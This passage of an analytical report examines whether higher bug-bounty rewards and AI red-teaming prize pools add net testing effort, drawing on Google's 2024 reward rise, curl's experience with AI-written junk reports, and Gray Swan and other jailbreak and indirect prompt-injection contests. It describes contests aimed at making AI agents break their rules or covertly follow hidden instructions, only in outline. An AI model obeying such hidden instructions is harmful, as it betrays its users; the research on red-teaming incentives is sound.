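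The study compares the main programme with two Google programmes that kept their old reward tables, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. If the higher reward drew people away from those two programmes, their losses would make the main programme's gain look bigger than it was. A comparison between neighbouring blood drives would have had this problem, but the Google comparison probably didn't, since very few people worked in both the main programme and the comparison programmes.

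The simplest test compares the average month before the rise with the average month after it, but this would also pick up any growth that was already under way. A stricter test, called a regression discontinuity, fits one line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the lines at that date. An immediate response to the reward produces a gap, but steady growth doesn't. Because a serious bug may take months to find, the test could miss a slow response.

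| | Before the rise | After the rise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main programme, bugs per month | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| Main programme, average pay per bug | $1,507 | $4,175 | +177% |
| Comparison programmes, bugs per month | 14.9 | 16.5 | +11% |
| Comparison programmes, average pay per bug | $1,783 | $3,142 | +76% |

Dividing the 37 per cent rise in bugs by the 177 per cent rise in pay gives an elasticity of 0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.45. Doubling the pay would therefore produce roughly a fifth more bugs, which is close to the earlier HackerOne estimate.

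Whether the reward caused the rise is less clear. The increase of 13 bugs a month is unlikely to be chance, but the jump test estimates a gap of 10 bugs, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more, which includes zero. A test for a change in the slope of the line, which should have detected a gradual response, found no significant change.

The overall increase also disappears when Wang and colleagues remove all bugs in Google Cloud products, which made up about 40 per cent of the main programme's bugs before the split. Publicity for the new Cloud programme may have brought in the extra reports. Google may also have drawn researchers away from ordinary bug hunting in December 2024, when it offered a large grant to a small group of the main programme's top researchers. The study leaves out bugs found under grants or at special events, so it would miss work done for the grant and understate the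 response to higher rewards. In the net gain formula, the grant counts as a concurrent campaign, so its hours belong in the total.

The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76 per cent although Google had not changed their reward tables, presumably because people reported a more valuable mix of bugs. Some of the 177 per cent rise in the main programme's average payment must also come from more valuable bugs, so an elasticity based on the posted rates could be quite different from 0.21.

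### More top-tier bugs and fewer ordinary ones

The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Tier 0 bugs rose by three a month, from roughly one every three months. The jump test shows an immediate increase of 2.3, which would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Both increases remained when Wang and colleagues removed the Cloud bugs.

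The elasticity for Tier 0 bugs is 7.2, but the interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4 because there were so few of these bugs before the pay rise. That range is too wide for an organiser to predict the effect of another rise.

Meanwhile, the share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by half, from about 29 to 14 per cent. Because total bugs rose, the number of Tier 2 bugs fell less steeply, from about ten a month to seven. That drop of about three a month roughly matches the gain in Tier 0. Google had raised Tier 2 rewards too, to as much as $75,000, so researchers apparently left work whose pay had gone up for work that paid even more. Some of the change could also be relabelling, because Google redrew its categories when it raised the rewards. The increase in exceptionally good reports is harder to explain that way.

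If a higher reward for the most dangerous jailbreaks drew testers away from milder problems in the same model, other AI laboratories would lose no testing effort.

### Who found the extra bugs

Veterans, the researchers who had reported to the programme before, found about the same share of all bugs after the pay rise as in earlier periods, but a larger share of the Tier 0 and exceptionally good ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that veterans had always been able to find such bugs and that the higher pay made the effort worthwhile.

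The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but several were unusually productive in their first six months, so the difference did not depend on any single person. Newcomers are people who had sent the programme no report since 2018, so they could include researchers returning after a long break.

Wang and colleagues explain these results by dividing researchers into professionals and incidental reporters. Incidental reporters notice a flaw while using a Google product and report it if the reward is worth the effort of writing it up, so a larger reward makes little difference to them. Most participants are probably incidental reporters, which would explain why the number of newcomers stayed flat. It may also explain why reports of Tier 3 bugs did not fall although their rewards stayed the same. Professionals respond more to pay and are the most likely to move hours from other work.

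None of the highly productive newcomers had come from another Google programme. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because Google's programmes cover different software and researchers rarely moved between them even before the rise. Wang and colleagues think the newcomers may have been working on similar software at other companies. They knew of no study that measured how readily researchers substitute one programme for another, and they call for one. The HackerOne studies come closest, but they measured the effect of new programmes, not of a pay rise.

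Productive newcomers to a better-paid AI bounty are quite likely to have come from a rival laboratory's programme, because testers can easily switch between chatbots. The Google study can't be used to estimate what fraction of their hours would be new.

The gain looks less certain over a longer period. Total bugs continued to rise in 2025, but Tier 0 and exceptionally good reports seemed to decline late in the year. Researchers may have found many of the best bugs soon after the pay rise, leaving fewer to find later. If so, the six-month figures overstate the lasting gain in findings, even if all the effort behind them was new. More newcomers also joined in 2025, either because news of the rewards had spread or because AI tools had made it easier to start.

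### What each extra bug cost

Before the rise, Google paid about $53,000 a month for 35.4 bugs, an average of $1,507 each. Afterwards, it paid about $202,000 a month for 48.3 bugs, an average of $4,175 each. Google paid about $148,000 more a month for 13 more bugs, or roughly $11,500 per extra bug. That is nearly three times the new average payment, because the higher rates also applied to bugs that people would have reported anyway. About $94,000 of the increase went on raising the average payment for the original 35 bugs a month, and $54,000 went on the 13 additional ones. Some of the $94,000 paid for better bugs.

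If half of the extra bugs came from work taken from other programmes, the cost per net bug doubles to about $23,000. The number of extra bugs is also uncertain, so the table below shows how the cost changes with that number and with the share taken from other programmes.

| Estimate of the increase | Extra bugs per month | Cost of each if all are new | Cost of each if half moved from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
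| Before-and-after comparison | 13 | $11,500 | $23,000 |
| Growth beyond that of the comparison programmes | 9 | $15,600 | $31,300 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 4 | $38,500 | $76,900 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 22 | $6,700 | $13,500 |

The second row assumes that without the pay rise, the number of bugs in the main programme would have grown by 11 per cent, as it did in the comparison programmes. The last two rows keep the extra spending at $148,000, although a different number of bugs would have changed that amount.

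Cost per bug may be the wrong measure for a company that mainly wanted top-tier bugs. If Google valued only the three extra Tier 0 bugs, each cost about $49,500, less than half the new maximum reward. For the software industry as a whole, each extra bug could cost much more, depending on what those researchers would otherwise have found at other companies.

The same calculation applies to invitation-only events. Google says an event for its Cloud products in June 2025 produced 130 reports and paid out $1.6 million, or about $12,300 per report. If the invited researchers would have sent half of those reports to the ordinary Cloud programme anyway, the event cost nearly $25,000 for each report it added, before subtracting the ordinary rewards Google would have paid for that half.

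These figures exclude the time Google's engineers spent checking reports. Checking can take a lot of time because most reports to the programme lead to no bug. AI tools have since increased that time.

### When a report costs almost nothing to write

The effort of writing a report used to keep most weak ones out of bug bounties. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a proper report takes a researcher 20 hours, which they value at $45 an hour. The report is worth writing only if it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being accepted. If an AI model can produce a plausible report for $5, a chance of one in 200 is enough. The same reward now attracts people who have barely looked for a flaw, and reviewers have to do the work that the reporters skipped.

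This happened to curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, started a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, and a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards. The bounty uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and cost a little over $100,000. In the early years, more than 15 per cent of reports described real flaws. In 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did, because many reports were "slop", AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist.

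Stenberg tried other remedies before ending the rewards. According to LWN's report on one of his talks, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open another account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

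HackerOne's figures show that reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. This suggests that money was not the only reason curl received so much junk. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the reason, but he did not know why curl received more junk than the others.

### curl's reports after the money stopped

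Reports fell at first, though some slop still arrived. In his weekly email, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, said it was too early to tell whether the lost reward or the move to GitHub had caused the decline. GitHub proved unsuitable for handling confidential reports, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, this time without a reward.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, that 15 to 16 per cent of them described real flaws, and that slop was no longer a problem. The next table scales his approximate figures so that average reports in 2025 equal 100.

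| Period | Reward | Reports | Share confirmed as flaws | Confirmed flaws | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | 40–50 | about 15% | 6–8 | 34–43 |
| 2025 | Yes | 100 | under 5% | under 5 | over 95 |
| Spring 2026 | No | about 200 | 15–16% | 30–32 | about 170 |

Confirmed flaws therefore rose at least sixfold after the money stopped. Unconfirmed reports rose too, but many were useful. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that, for most of 2026, about 43 per cent described ordinary bugs with no effect on security. The team had to check six or seven reports to find each real flaw, down from more than 20 in 2025.

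Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the improvement than the end of the bounty. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg answered that the tools had changed, not the project. Volunteers and companies could suddenly find real flaws with AI, whether or not curl paid them. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same thing.

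The change had begun before the bounty ended. In *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, Stenberg reported that three real flaws were awaiting publication, all found with AI tools. Reports doubled relative to the 2025 average, but that rise may also have started while curl was still paying. curl received seven reports in one week of November 2025, according to *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2025*, and seven in one week of April 2026, according to *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, though two single weeks are weak evidence.

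Pay may still have had an effect that the tools concealed. Google's elasticity of 0.21 implies that a programme loses about a fifth of its bugs when its pay falls to zero. If that applied to curl, keeping the reward would have raised the 31 or so confirmed flaws in the table to about 39. A loss of eight would be hidden by a rise from under 5 to 31. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* that no reporter had yet questioned the lack of a reward, but people who cared most about money would probably have gone elsewhere without writing to him.

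curl's experience does show that a large amount of useful testing can continue without a bounty. It says little about whether people worked more hours. AI tools raise the number of findings per hour, and someone who leaves a model running overnight may spend only minutes on each report. If testers automate jailbreaking in the same way, an AI laboratory could receive twice as many jailbreaks from half as many hours of human work. A rise in findings after a new prize would then be even weaker evidence of extra effort than it was for Google in 2024.

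Some of the work on curl was also paid for by other means. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week of examining its code. This produced 22 issues, and as of *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed flaw. In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent 45 claimed flaws, of which curl confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. An Anthropic employee using the same scanner had found one of the worst curl flaws in years, which Stenberg described in October. A study of curl's own spending would include none of this effort, although those engineers could have spent the hours on other software.

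### A month without reports

Closing a programme for a fixed period tests whether people delay their reports, since they could instead report a flaw somewhere else or forget about it. In July 2026, curl's maintainers took no vulnerability reports so that they could recover from months of overwork. Stenberg (2026) expected that delayed reports might arrive in August, with more duplicates than usual.

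The number of flaws fixed in each release is a rough measure of what happened. On 12 June, about six weeks after the previous release, 18 confirmed flaws were waiting for the next one. The release after that followed a ten-week cycle that included July, and fixed nine. The October release came after only six weeks and fixed 22.

The dip followed by a rise would fit people saving their reports until curl reopened. But October's figure is only slightly higher than June's, so most of the flaws missing from the earlier release apparently did not turn up later. People may have reported fewer flaws, or the team may have rejected more because it raised the standard for what counts as a minor flaw during 2026. Release counts also depend on how quickly maintainers confirm reports, so they do not show when people did the testing.

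With no reports to check during the pause, the maintainers returned to reviewing new features and improving documentation. In a laboratory with a small safety team, checking reports could likewise take time from internal red-teaming, which would reduce the net gain from a bounty.

### The Internet Bug Bounty and Chrome

In spring 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, which had been paying for flaws in open-source software since 2012, stopped taking submissions. Software companies had funded it, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Finding flaws had received 80 per cent of its payouts and fixing them 20 per cent. HackerOne, which ran the programme, said AI had upset the balance between finding and fixing. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) likewise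 attributes the pause to projects receiving more reports than they could handle.

This decision ended rewards at projects that had not chosen to end them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had relied on the fund since 2016 and paused its bounty when the money stopped (Node.js, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). It would make a better test case than curl because its volume of reports had been steady and its pay stopped for an outside reason. An analyst could compare its valid and invalid reports before and after the pause with those of a similar project that kept paying, but no such comparison appears to have been published.

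The pause also stopped rewards across the whole fund, so researchers couldn't move to another project in it, as they could have if only Node.js had stopped paying. They could work unpaid, move to a company's bounty or stop. The total loss of hours spent on open-source software could therefore be greater than the response at any one project would suggest.

Google cut some rewards and raised others. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in the Chrome browser fell to $500, with higher payments for flaws that attackers could more easily exploit. Researchers noticed that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous value. For Android, the top reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, and Google gave priority to flaws that AI tools find harder to detect. Google still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025.

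Google appears to be lowering the pay for work that AI has made easy and raising it for work that still takes expert time. Under the old base reward for Chrome, Google would have paid for findings that its own tools or an unpaid volunteer with an AI model might soon have produced anyway. The new rates should reduce that waste, but they could also drive away skilled people who earned a living from a steady supply of middling Chrome bugs.

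Google has not published counts of valid and invalid Chrome reports since the cut. Even with those counts, the effect of lower pay would be hard to isolate, because Google also began asking for short reports with proof that the bug exists, and that rule alone could reduce weak reports. Reports to Firefox, Chrome's closest equivalent among open-source browsers, would be better evidence of displacement. If they rose among people who had previously worked on Chrome, that would show the lower pay had moved effort between programmes. A general rise would not be enough, since AI tools were already increasing Firefox reports.

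## Records of paid AI red-teaming campaigns

Organisers of AI red-teaming contests usually publish the size of the prize pool and often the number of participants. They rarely publish what participants did before or after the contest or on other platforms, so most of the figures needed to calculate the net gain in effort are missing. The closest thing to a comparison of large and small rewards is a pair of contests that Gray Swan ran on the same platform.

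### Two contests with the same prize money per person

In the first contest, almost 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their rules, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The second contest covered only indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants.

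| | Agent challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 days (8 March to 6 April 2025) | 3 weeks (results in March 2026) |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Prize money per participant | $86 | $86 |
| Attempts per participant | 900 | 585 |
| Attempts per dollar of prize money | 10.5 | 6.8 |

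Dziemian and colleagues report 271,588 attempts in the second contest after removing duplicates. They mention more than 240,000 in their introduction, and CAISI gives more than 250,000. Both of these figures are minimums, so they are consistent with the exact count.

The first contest had 4.3 times the prize money and 4.3 times the participants, which gives an elasticity of 1. But an elasticity can be calculated from any two contests, whether or not the money affected turnout. The simple contest model described earlier predicts a much weaker response, with turnout rising from 464 people to about 960 for the larger pool.

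The first contest also lasted longer, which gave people more time to hear about it and more days to work. Participants averaged about 30 attempts a day in the first contest and 28 in the second, so much of the difference in attempts per person could come from the extra days. The figure of 28 is uncertain because Dziemian and colleagues left an opening round out of their final results. If their attempt count covers only the two main weeks, the daily rate was about 42.

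The tasks differed too. The agent challenge included ordinary conversations with a model as well as indirect attacks. In the second contest, entrants usually had to keep the agent's user from noticing the attack. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If he is right, the second contest might have attracted fewer people even with a pool of $171,800.

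Gray Swan also promoted the agent challenge with rewards outside the prize pool. Its launch post, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, offered five laptops, with better odds for people who invited friends. The ten best performers won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Someone who entered for an interview would count in the turnout but might have entered even if the prize pool had been much smaller.

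Early entrants did not know that the pool would be $171,800. The launch post advertised more than $130,000 in prizes and giveaways. Google DeepMind and Anthropic later joined as sponsors, and Gray Swan announced on 2 April, four days before the contest closed, that the pool had grown to $170,000. At $130,000, the prize money per participant would have been about $65. Comparing daily sign-ups before and after the increase would be more informative than comparing the contest with the second one, because the organiser and platform stayed the same. However, new tasks appeared every week, so a rise in sign-ups might have been a response to those. Gray Swan does not appear to have published daily sign-ups.

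### Who received the money

Most entrants earned nothing, so the average of $86 is also a poor guide to typical earnings. Gray Swan (2025) paid cash to 161 people, about 8 per cent of participants in the agent challenge. The top ten received about $53,700 in total, nearly a third of the pool, and the other 151 winners averaged about $780. Some prizes went to first-timers, which may have encouraged beginners more than a larger first prize would have.

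The five leaders tied on 924 successful breaks each, and speed decided their order. With 22 models in the contest, that is exactly 42 breaks per model, so they had probably achieved every break that counted. If so, a bigger prize could not have brought more counted breaks from these five. Once they reached the limit, they had little reason to keep working on this contest and might have moved to another.

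Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of people did much of the work in the second contest. As on HackerOne, losing a few of the most active participants to a rival could do more harm than losing many casual entrants, even though turnout would fall less.

### Other contests

The ratio of $86 per person does not hold when other organisers' contests are included. Pangea, an AI security company, held a month-long contest in March 2025 that attracted more than 800 people, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The prize was $10,000, according to CIO Influence's *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities*. That is less than $12.50 per participant. At $86 each, the same prize would have attracted about 116 people.

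Pangea's contest also overlapped with most of the agent challenge. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists a separate Gray Swan contest on image-based attacks, announced on 12 March, four days after the agent challenge began. These contests may have taken hours from the agent challenge, or their publicity may have brought it more entrants. A list of people who entered more than one contest would help separate the two effects, but no organiser appears to have published one.

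Stormrae, a company that recruits people to test AI, attracted far more people with less money. In a press release, Stormrae (2026) claimed 14,959 participants in a challenge that paid just over $28,000, an average of less than $2 per participant. They sent 64,526 messages, about four per person. The 464 people in Gray Swan's second contest made roughly four times as many attempts in total. Participants in Stormrae's challenge could also buy credits, and 70 per cent of that money went into the prize pool. The pool grew partly because people took part, so its final size can't be treated as the cause of the turnout.

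Gray Swan's next contest after the agent challenge had a pool of $20,000, according to its *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*. Croft's *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* says only that "hundreds" took part. A fall from almost 2,000 people to hundreds about a month later looks like the dip that followed rewarded blood drives, but the smaller pool could also explain it. At $86 per person, $20,000 would have attracted only about 230 people even if nobody was tired. The more specialised subject may also have reduced turnout.

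The table below lists these campaigns in order with others since 2023, with a dash for each missing figure. None of the published accounts appears to include the number of participants who had entered an earlier campaign.

| Campaign | Dates | Prize money | Participants | Volume of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON Generative Red Team Challenge | 2023 | — | about 2,500 | — |
| SaTML conference contest | 2024 | — | 163 teams | 137,063 chats |
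| Gray Swan jailbreaking championship | from September 2024 | $40,000 | — | — |
| Pangea contest | March 2025 | $10,000 | over 800 | nearly 330,000 attempts |
| Gray Swan agent challenge | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts |
| Gray Swan reasoning contest | 10 to 31 May 2025 | $20,000 | "hundreds" | — |
| OpenAI contest on Kaggle | August 2025 | $500,000 | — | — |
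| Gray Swan indirect prompt injection contest | 3 weeks, results in March 2026 | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 attempts |
| Stormrae challenge | results in March 2026 | over $28,000 | 14,959 | 64,526 messages |
| Singapore challenge | 2026 | — | over 80 | — |
| CrowdStrike contest | from 31 August 2026 | $100,000 | — | — |
| Gray Swan's largest contest | 20 October to 2 November 2026 | $300,000 | — | — |
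| Gray Swan Hazard Hunt | 16 to 27 November 2026 | — | 4,508 | 5.7 million messages |

The last two columns mix different units. The SaTML contest, held for a machine learning conference, counted all 163 registered teams, though only 35 of them broke at least one defence, according to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). Some organisers count whole conversations and others count each message, so the same person's work could be recorded as ten attempts or a hundred. The counts also don't separate messages that people typed from those they generated with software.

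The figure for DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, comes from Stormrae, which used it to show that its own challenge was bigger. According to *DEF CON 33*, Gray Swan ran a five-day contest at the 2025 conference and handed out the link on stickers, so most entrants had probably already set aside those days for the conference. They might otherwise have spent the hours they used to break a model at talks or other contests in the same building, and online platforms would have no record of that shift.

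### Bounties from AI companies

Google's payments for AI flaws grew quickly from a small base. The company started paying for flaws in generative AI in October 2023. In the first year, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. In 2025 it paid $890,000 for AI flaws, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. That total included $400,000 for 70 valid reports at a single event in Tokyo, about $5,700 per report, and $390,000 through a separate programme for AI products that opened in October.

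Because one event accounted for 45 per cent of the money, the annual total is a poor guide to how much people worked during the rest of the year. The number of paid reports also depends on which work a company pays for. Google did not pay for jailbreaks in its first year, although it knew that many researchers were studying them. If a company starts paying for work that people already do, its paid reports rise even if nobody works more.

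The number of researchers paid across all of Google's bounties rose 13 per cent, from 660 in 2024 to 747 in 2025. The average amount each received rose 28 per cent, from about $17,900 to $22,900. Google raised its pay in 2024, so 2025 was the first full year after the increase. Most of the growth in spending came from larger sums per person, which could reflect higher rates, more serious bugs or longer hours.

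OpenAI's largest prize pool was for a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that the contest offered $500,000 for previously unreported faults. Those terms reward originality more than volume, so two strong findings might be more useful to OpenAI than thousands of repeated attempts. OpenAI has published the rewards and dates for its biosafety bounties, but apparently not the hours people worked.

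Anthropic estimated in early 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat one of its safeguards, for a reward of up to $15,000. That is about 16 hours each, a more useful figure than a count of attempts.

### Singapore's challenge

Singapore's government runs a smaller exercise that tests AI systems in several Asian languages. The 2026 edition had over 80 participants from 14 countries, according to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), by the country's media and communications regulator, IMDA. There were prizes for the three best participants in English and for the top participants from each country in regional languages, but the source does not give the value of the prizes.

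The first edition, in 2024, had participants from nine countries. The increase to 14 could easily have come from recruitment, since IMDA worked with a partner institution in each country. IMDA also changed the subject from harmful stereotypes to leaks of private data, so the two editions would be hard to compare even if it had published the prize money for both.

IMDA recorded how long some tasks took. One participant needed 1.09 hours to get protected information out of an application in English, while the same application disclosed it immediately in Khmer. Each result counts as one success. Without the times, an organiser might attribute a rise in findings to a higher prize when it came from adding an easier language.

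### The crowded autumn of 2026

Several well-funded contests took place close together in the second half of 2026. CrowdStrike, a security company, launched one on 31 August with a $100,000 prize pool and said that anyone who could type could play (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). It had launched another AI challenge in February, so researchers could compare turnout for the two if they accounted for differences in prizes and publicity.

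Gray Swan's $300,000 contest began on 20 October. The company announced the prize pool as the largest ever, although OpenAI's had been larger a year earlier. Two weeks after the $300,000 contest ended, Gray Swan opened the Hazard Hunt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red-teamers beneath the Hazard Hunt, of whom 1,179 achieved at least one break. The layout suggests these figures are for the Hazard Hunt alone.

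That would be more than twice the turnout of the agent challenge, which makes a large loss of interest after the October contest unlikely. But turnout might have been higher without that contest, or the October prize might have brought in people who then stayed. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing the Hazard Hunt's prize money, October's turnout and how many people entered both.

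### Repeat participation and the weeks between contests

The only evidence on how individuals divide their time is anecdotal. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who competed in more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform in almost a year and earned $10,000. These must be individual tasks, because the company had held only 19 contests by December 2026. Bettridge began jailbreaking for fun and continued after he started to earn money. The profile does not cover which other platforms he used or whether he worked more in weeks with a prize.

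Membership figures don't measure repeat participation, since someone who joined in 2024 and never returned may still count as a member. Gray Swan has at different times claimed more than 6,600 community members and more than 23,000 people, while Kahn reported about 15,000 based on its group on Discord, a chat service. Fredrikson told Kahn that the community had not shrunk, but only because Gray Swan had worked hard to keep people engaged. This suggests that many would have left between contests without that work, though he did not give the number of active testers.

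Gray Swan probably has the data to show whether paid contests displace other red-teaming on its platform. Its Proving Ground releases new challenges every week to keep people in practice between major contests, and at one point its website listed no prize money for them. If regular participants did fewer of these challenges during a paid contest, that would be evidence of displacement. A drop after the contest would suggest rest or lost interest. As far as public records show, the company has not published weekly activity or the number of people who return after a contest.

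Even those logs would not include work on other platforms. People use pseudonyms, which may differ from site to site. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI laboratories, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. If its best testers move from a public contest to a private one, public turnout falls even though the testers may be working longer hours.

Gray Swan could match its own accounts across public and private contests without publishing anyone's name. Matching accounts across companies would require rivals to cooperate or participants to say where else they had worked.

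### Changes that had nothing to do with pay

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, as it explained the following month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The halt reduced the work available to outside testers without changing what contests or bounties paid. Some testers may have used the time to rest, take other contracts or enter contests.

Suppose the halt freed 500 hours and testers spent 200 of them on a new contest that autumn. Compared with a spring contest, the new one would appear to have attracted 200 extra hours with its prize, although those hours were available because Anthropic had cancelled other work. Total evaluation across the industry would fall by 300 hours, and an analyst who looked at that figure instead might wrongly conclude that the contest had done harm.

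The problem is worse when an organiser compares its contest only with an earlier one of its own. Gray Swan's October contest, for example, came with a redesigned platform, which could also have affected turnout.

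## The supply of contractors and auditors

When Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, outside testers were left with spare time. The promises of audits that followed in the autumn of 2026 left laboratories wanting more auditing than the existing specialists could easily supply. In such a shortage, higher pay may only move the same people from one laboratory to another. It adds hours of auditing if skilled people have time to spare or newcomers can learn the work.

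### What bug hunters say they want

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, ran three studies of bug hunters. In the first survey, 56 people listed the factors that affected their choices. In another, 159 people rated the resulting 54 factors. The researchers also interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

The researchers converted the ratings into scores. The chance that a hunter rates one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rate money above learning only slightly more than half the time.

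| Benefit of bug hunting | Score | Chance that a hunter rates money above it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | — |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career | 0.091 | 68% |
| Helping to make the internet secure | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |

In the survey, the most important factor in hunters' choice between programmes was scope, meaning the range of systems and flaws that a programme accepts. Scope scored 0.156, the expected reward 0.120, and a programme's table of rates 0.117. Scope may have come first only because the survey counted the reward and the table of rates separately, though both concern money. Familiarity with the technology scored 0.113, almost as much as the expected reward.

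Eight of the 24 interviewees said that other motives mattered more to them than money. One looked for programmes that paid nothing, because their flaws were easier to find. Another would report a flaw whatever the pay, because they wanted to make companies secure. This count is not a reliable estimate of how common the view is, since each interviewee had time to discuss only some of the factors.

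Many hunters may have hours to spare. More than half of those in the larger survey spent ten hours a week or less on bounties, and only about a tenth spent 30 or more. Lack of time scored 0.043 as a challenge, compared with 0.130 for slow or missing replies from programme managers. Quicker replies might therefore bring in extra work without higher pay. But the survey probably understates the shortage of time, because it reached only people who were already hunting.

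Five interviewees, including one who thought they could earn more than $150,000 a year, said that uncertain income had also stopped them from hunting for bounties full time. A steady fee could attract such people even if they earned no more on average than they would from bounties.

### Why people red-team language models

Much of the early red-teaming of language models was informal. *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, a 2023 study based on 28 in-depth interviews, describes a surge of interest in late 2022, when capable models became easy to use in a chat window and formal red teams barely existed. Easy access to a new kind of system seems to have attracted people, so a laboratory might gain testers by making a model easy to access as well as by paying more.

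*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who study red-teaming. Some wanted to observe how ordinary users attack models, while others wanted to fill technical gaps or make models safer afterwards. Some were responding to their organisations' priorities. Their training also influenced how they defined the work. One participant used "red-teaming" to mean having one language model attack another, which takes different skills from typing attacks by hand. Two people who call themselves red-teamers may therefore be unable to do each other's jobs.

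Stated motives are weak evidence of how people respond to a change in pay. Someone who tests models for fun may still choose the better-paid of two equally enjoyable contests. If their total hours stay the same, the money has only moved their effort from one contest to the other, even though they would truthfully say that they don't do it for the money. People may also be reluctant to admit that they care about pay. Surveys of blood donors predicted poorly which rewards would work.

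Akgul and colleagues warn that the bug hunters in their sample may have exaggerated their success, and that the $20 gift card for an interview may have appealed most to those who earn little from bounties. Those hunters' views are a poor guide to what would attract a leading specialist.

### More shifts, less effort in each

A better test is to change people's pay and record what they do. Fehr and Goette (*Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?*, 2007) did this with bicycle messengers in Zurich, who earned a percentage of the value of their deliveries and could choose how many shifts to work. The researchers randomly divided the messengers into two groups and raised each group's commission by about 25 per cent for four weeks, at different times, so that each group served as a comparison for the other.

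Messengers on the higher commission worked over a third more shifts but brought in about 6 per cent less revenue per shift, so their total revenue rose by roughly 30 per cent. The elasticity was therefore about 1.4 for shifts, about 1.2 for total revenue, and negative for effort within a shift.

Tiredness could explain the lower effort, but Fehr and Goette found evidence for another cause. A separate lottery experiment identified messengers who particularly disliked losses, and only those messengers worked less hard per shift. They may have had a daily target in mind and felt any shortfall as a loss. A higher commission would get them to the target sooner, and they would then ease off. A red-teamer paid per finding might likewise spend more evenings on a contest but do less in each one.

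Bug hunters, with elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2, seem to respond much less strongly than the messengers did. Part of the gap may arise because the bounty studies counted reports, and people can work longer hours without filing more reports.

Even so, the extra shifts were not necessarily a net gain in work. Delivery records do not show whether messengers gave up leisure, study or another job to do them. Because the higher commission lasted only four weeks, messengers also had a reason to work as much as possible during that time. Testers have the same reason during an annual contest, but not after a permanent rise in their hourly rate.

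### The price of changing a specialist's subject

Messengers already knew how to do the extra work, but an evaluator may have to learn a new subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money persuades biomedical scientists to do this. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each call for proposals matched scientists' earlier work, and looked at who applied.

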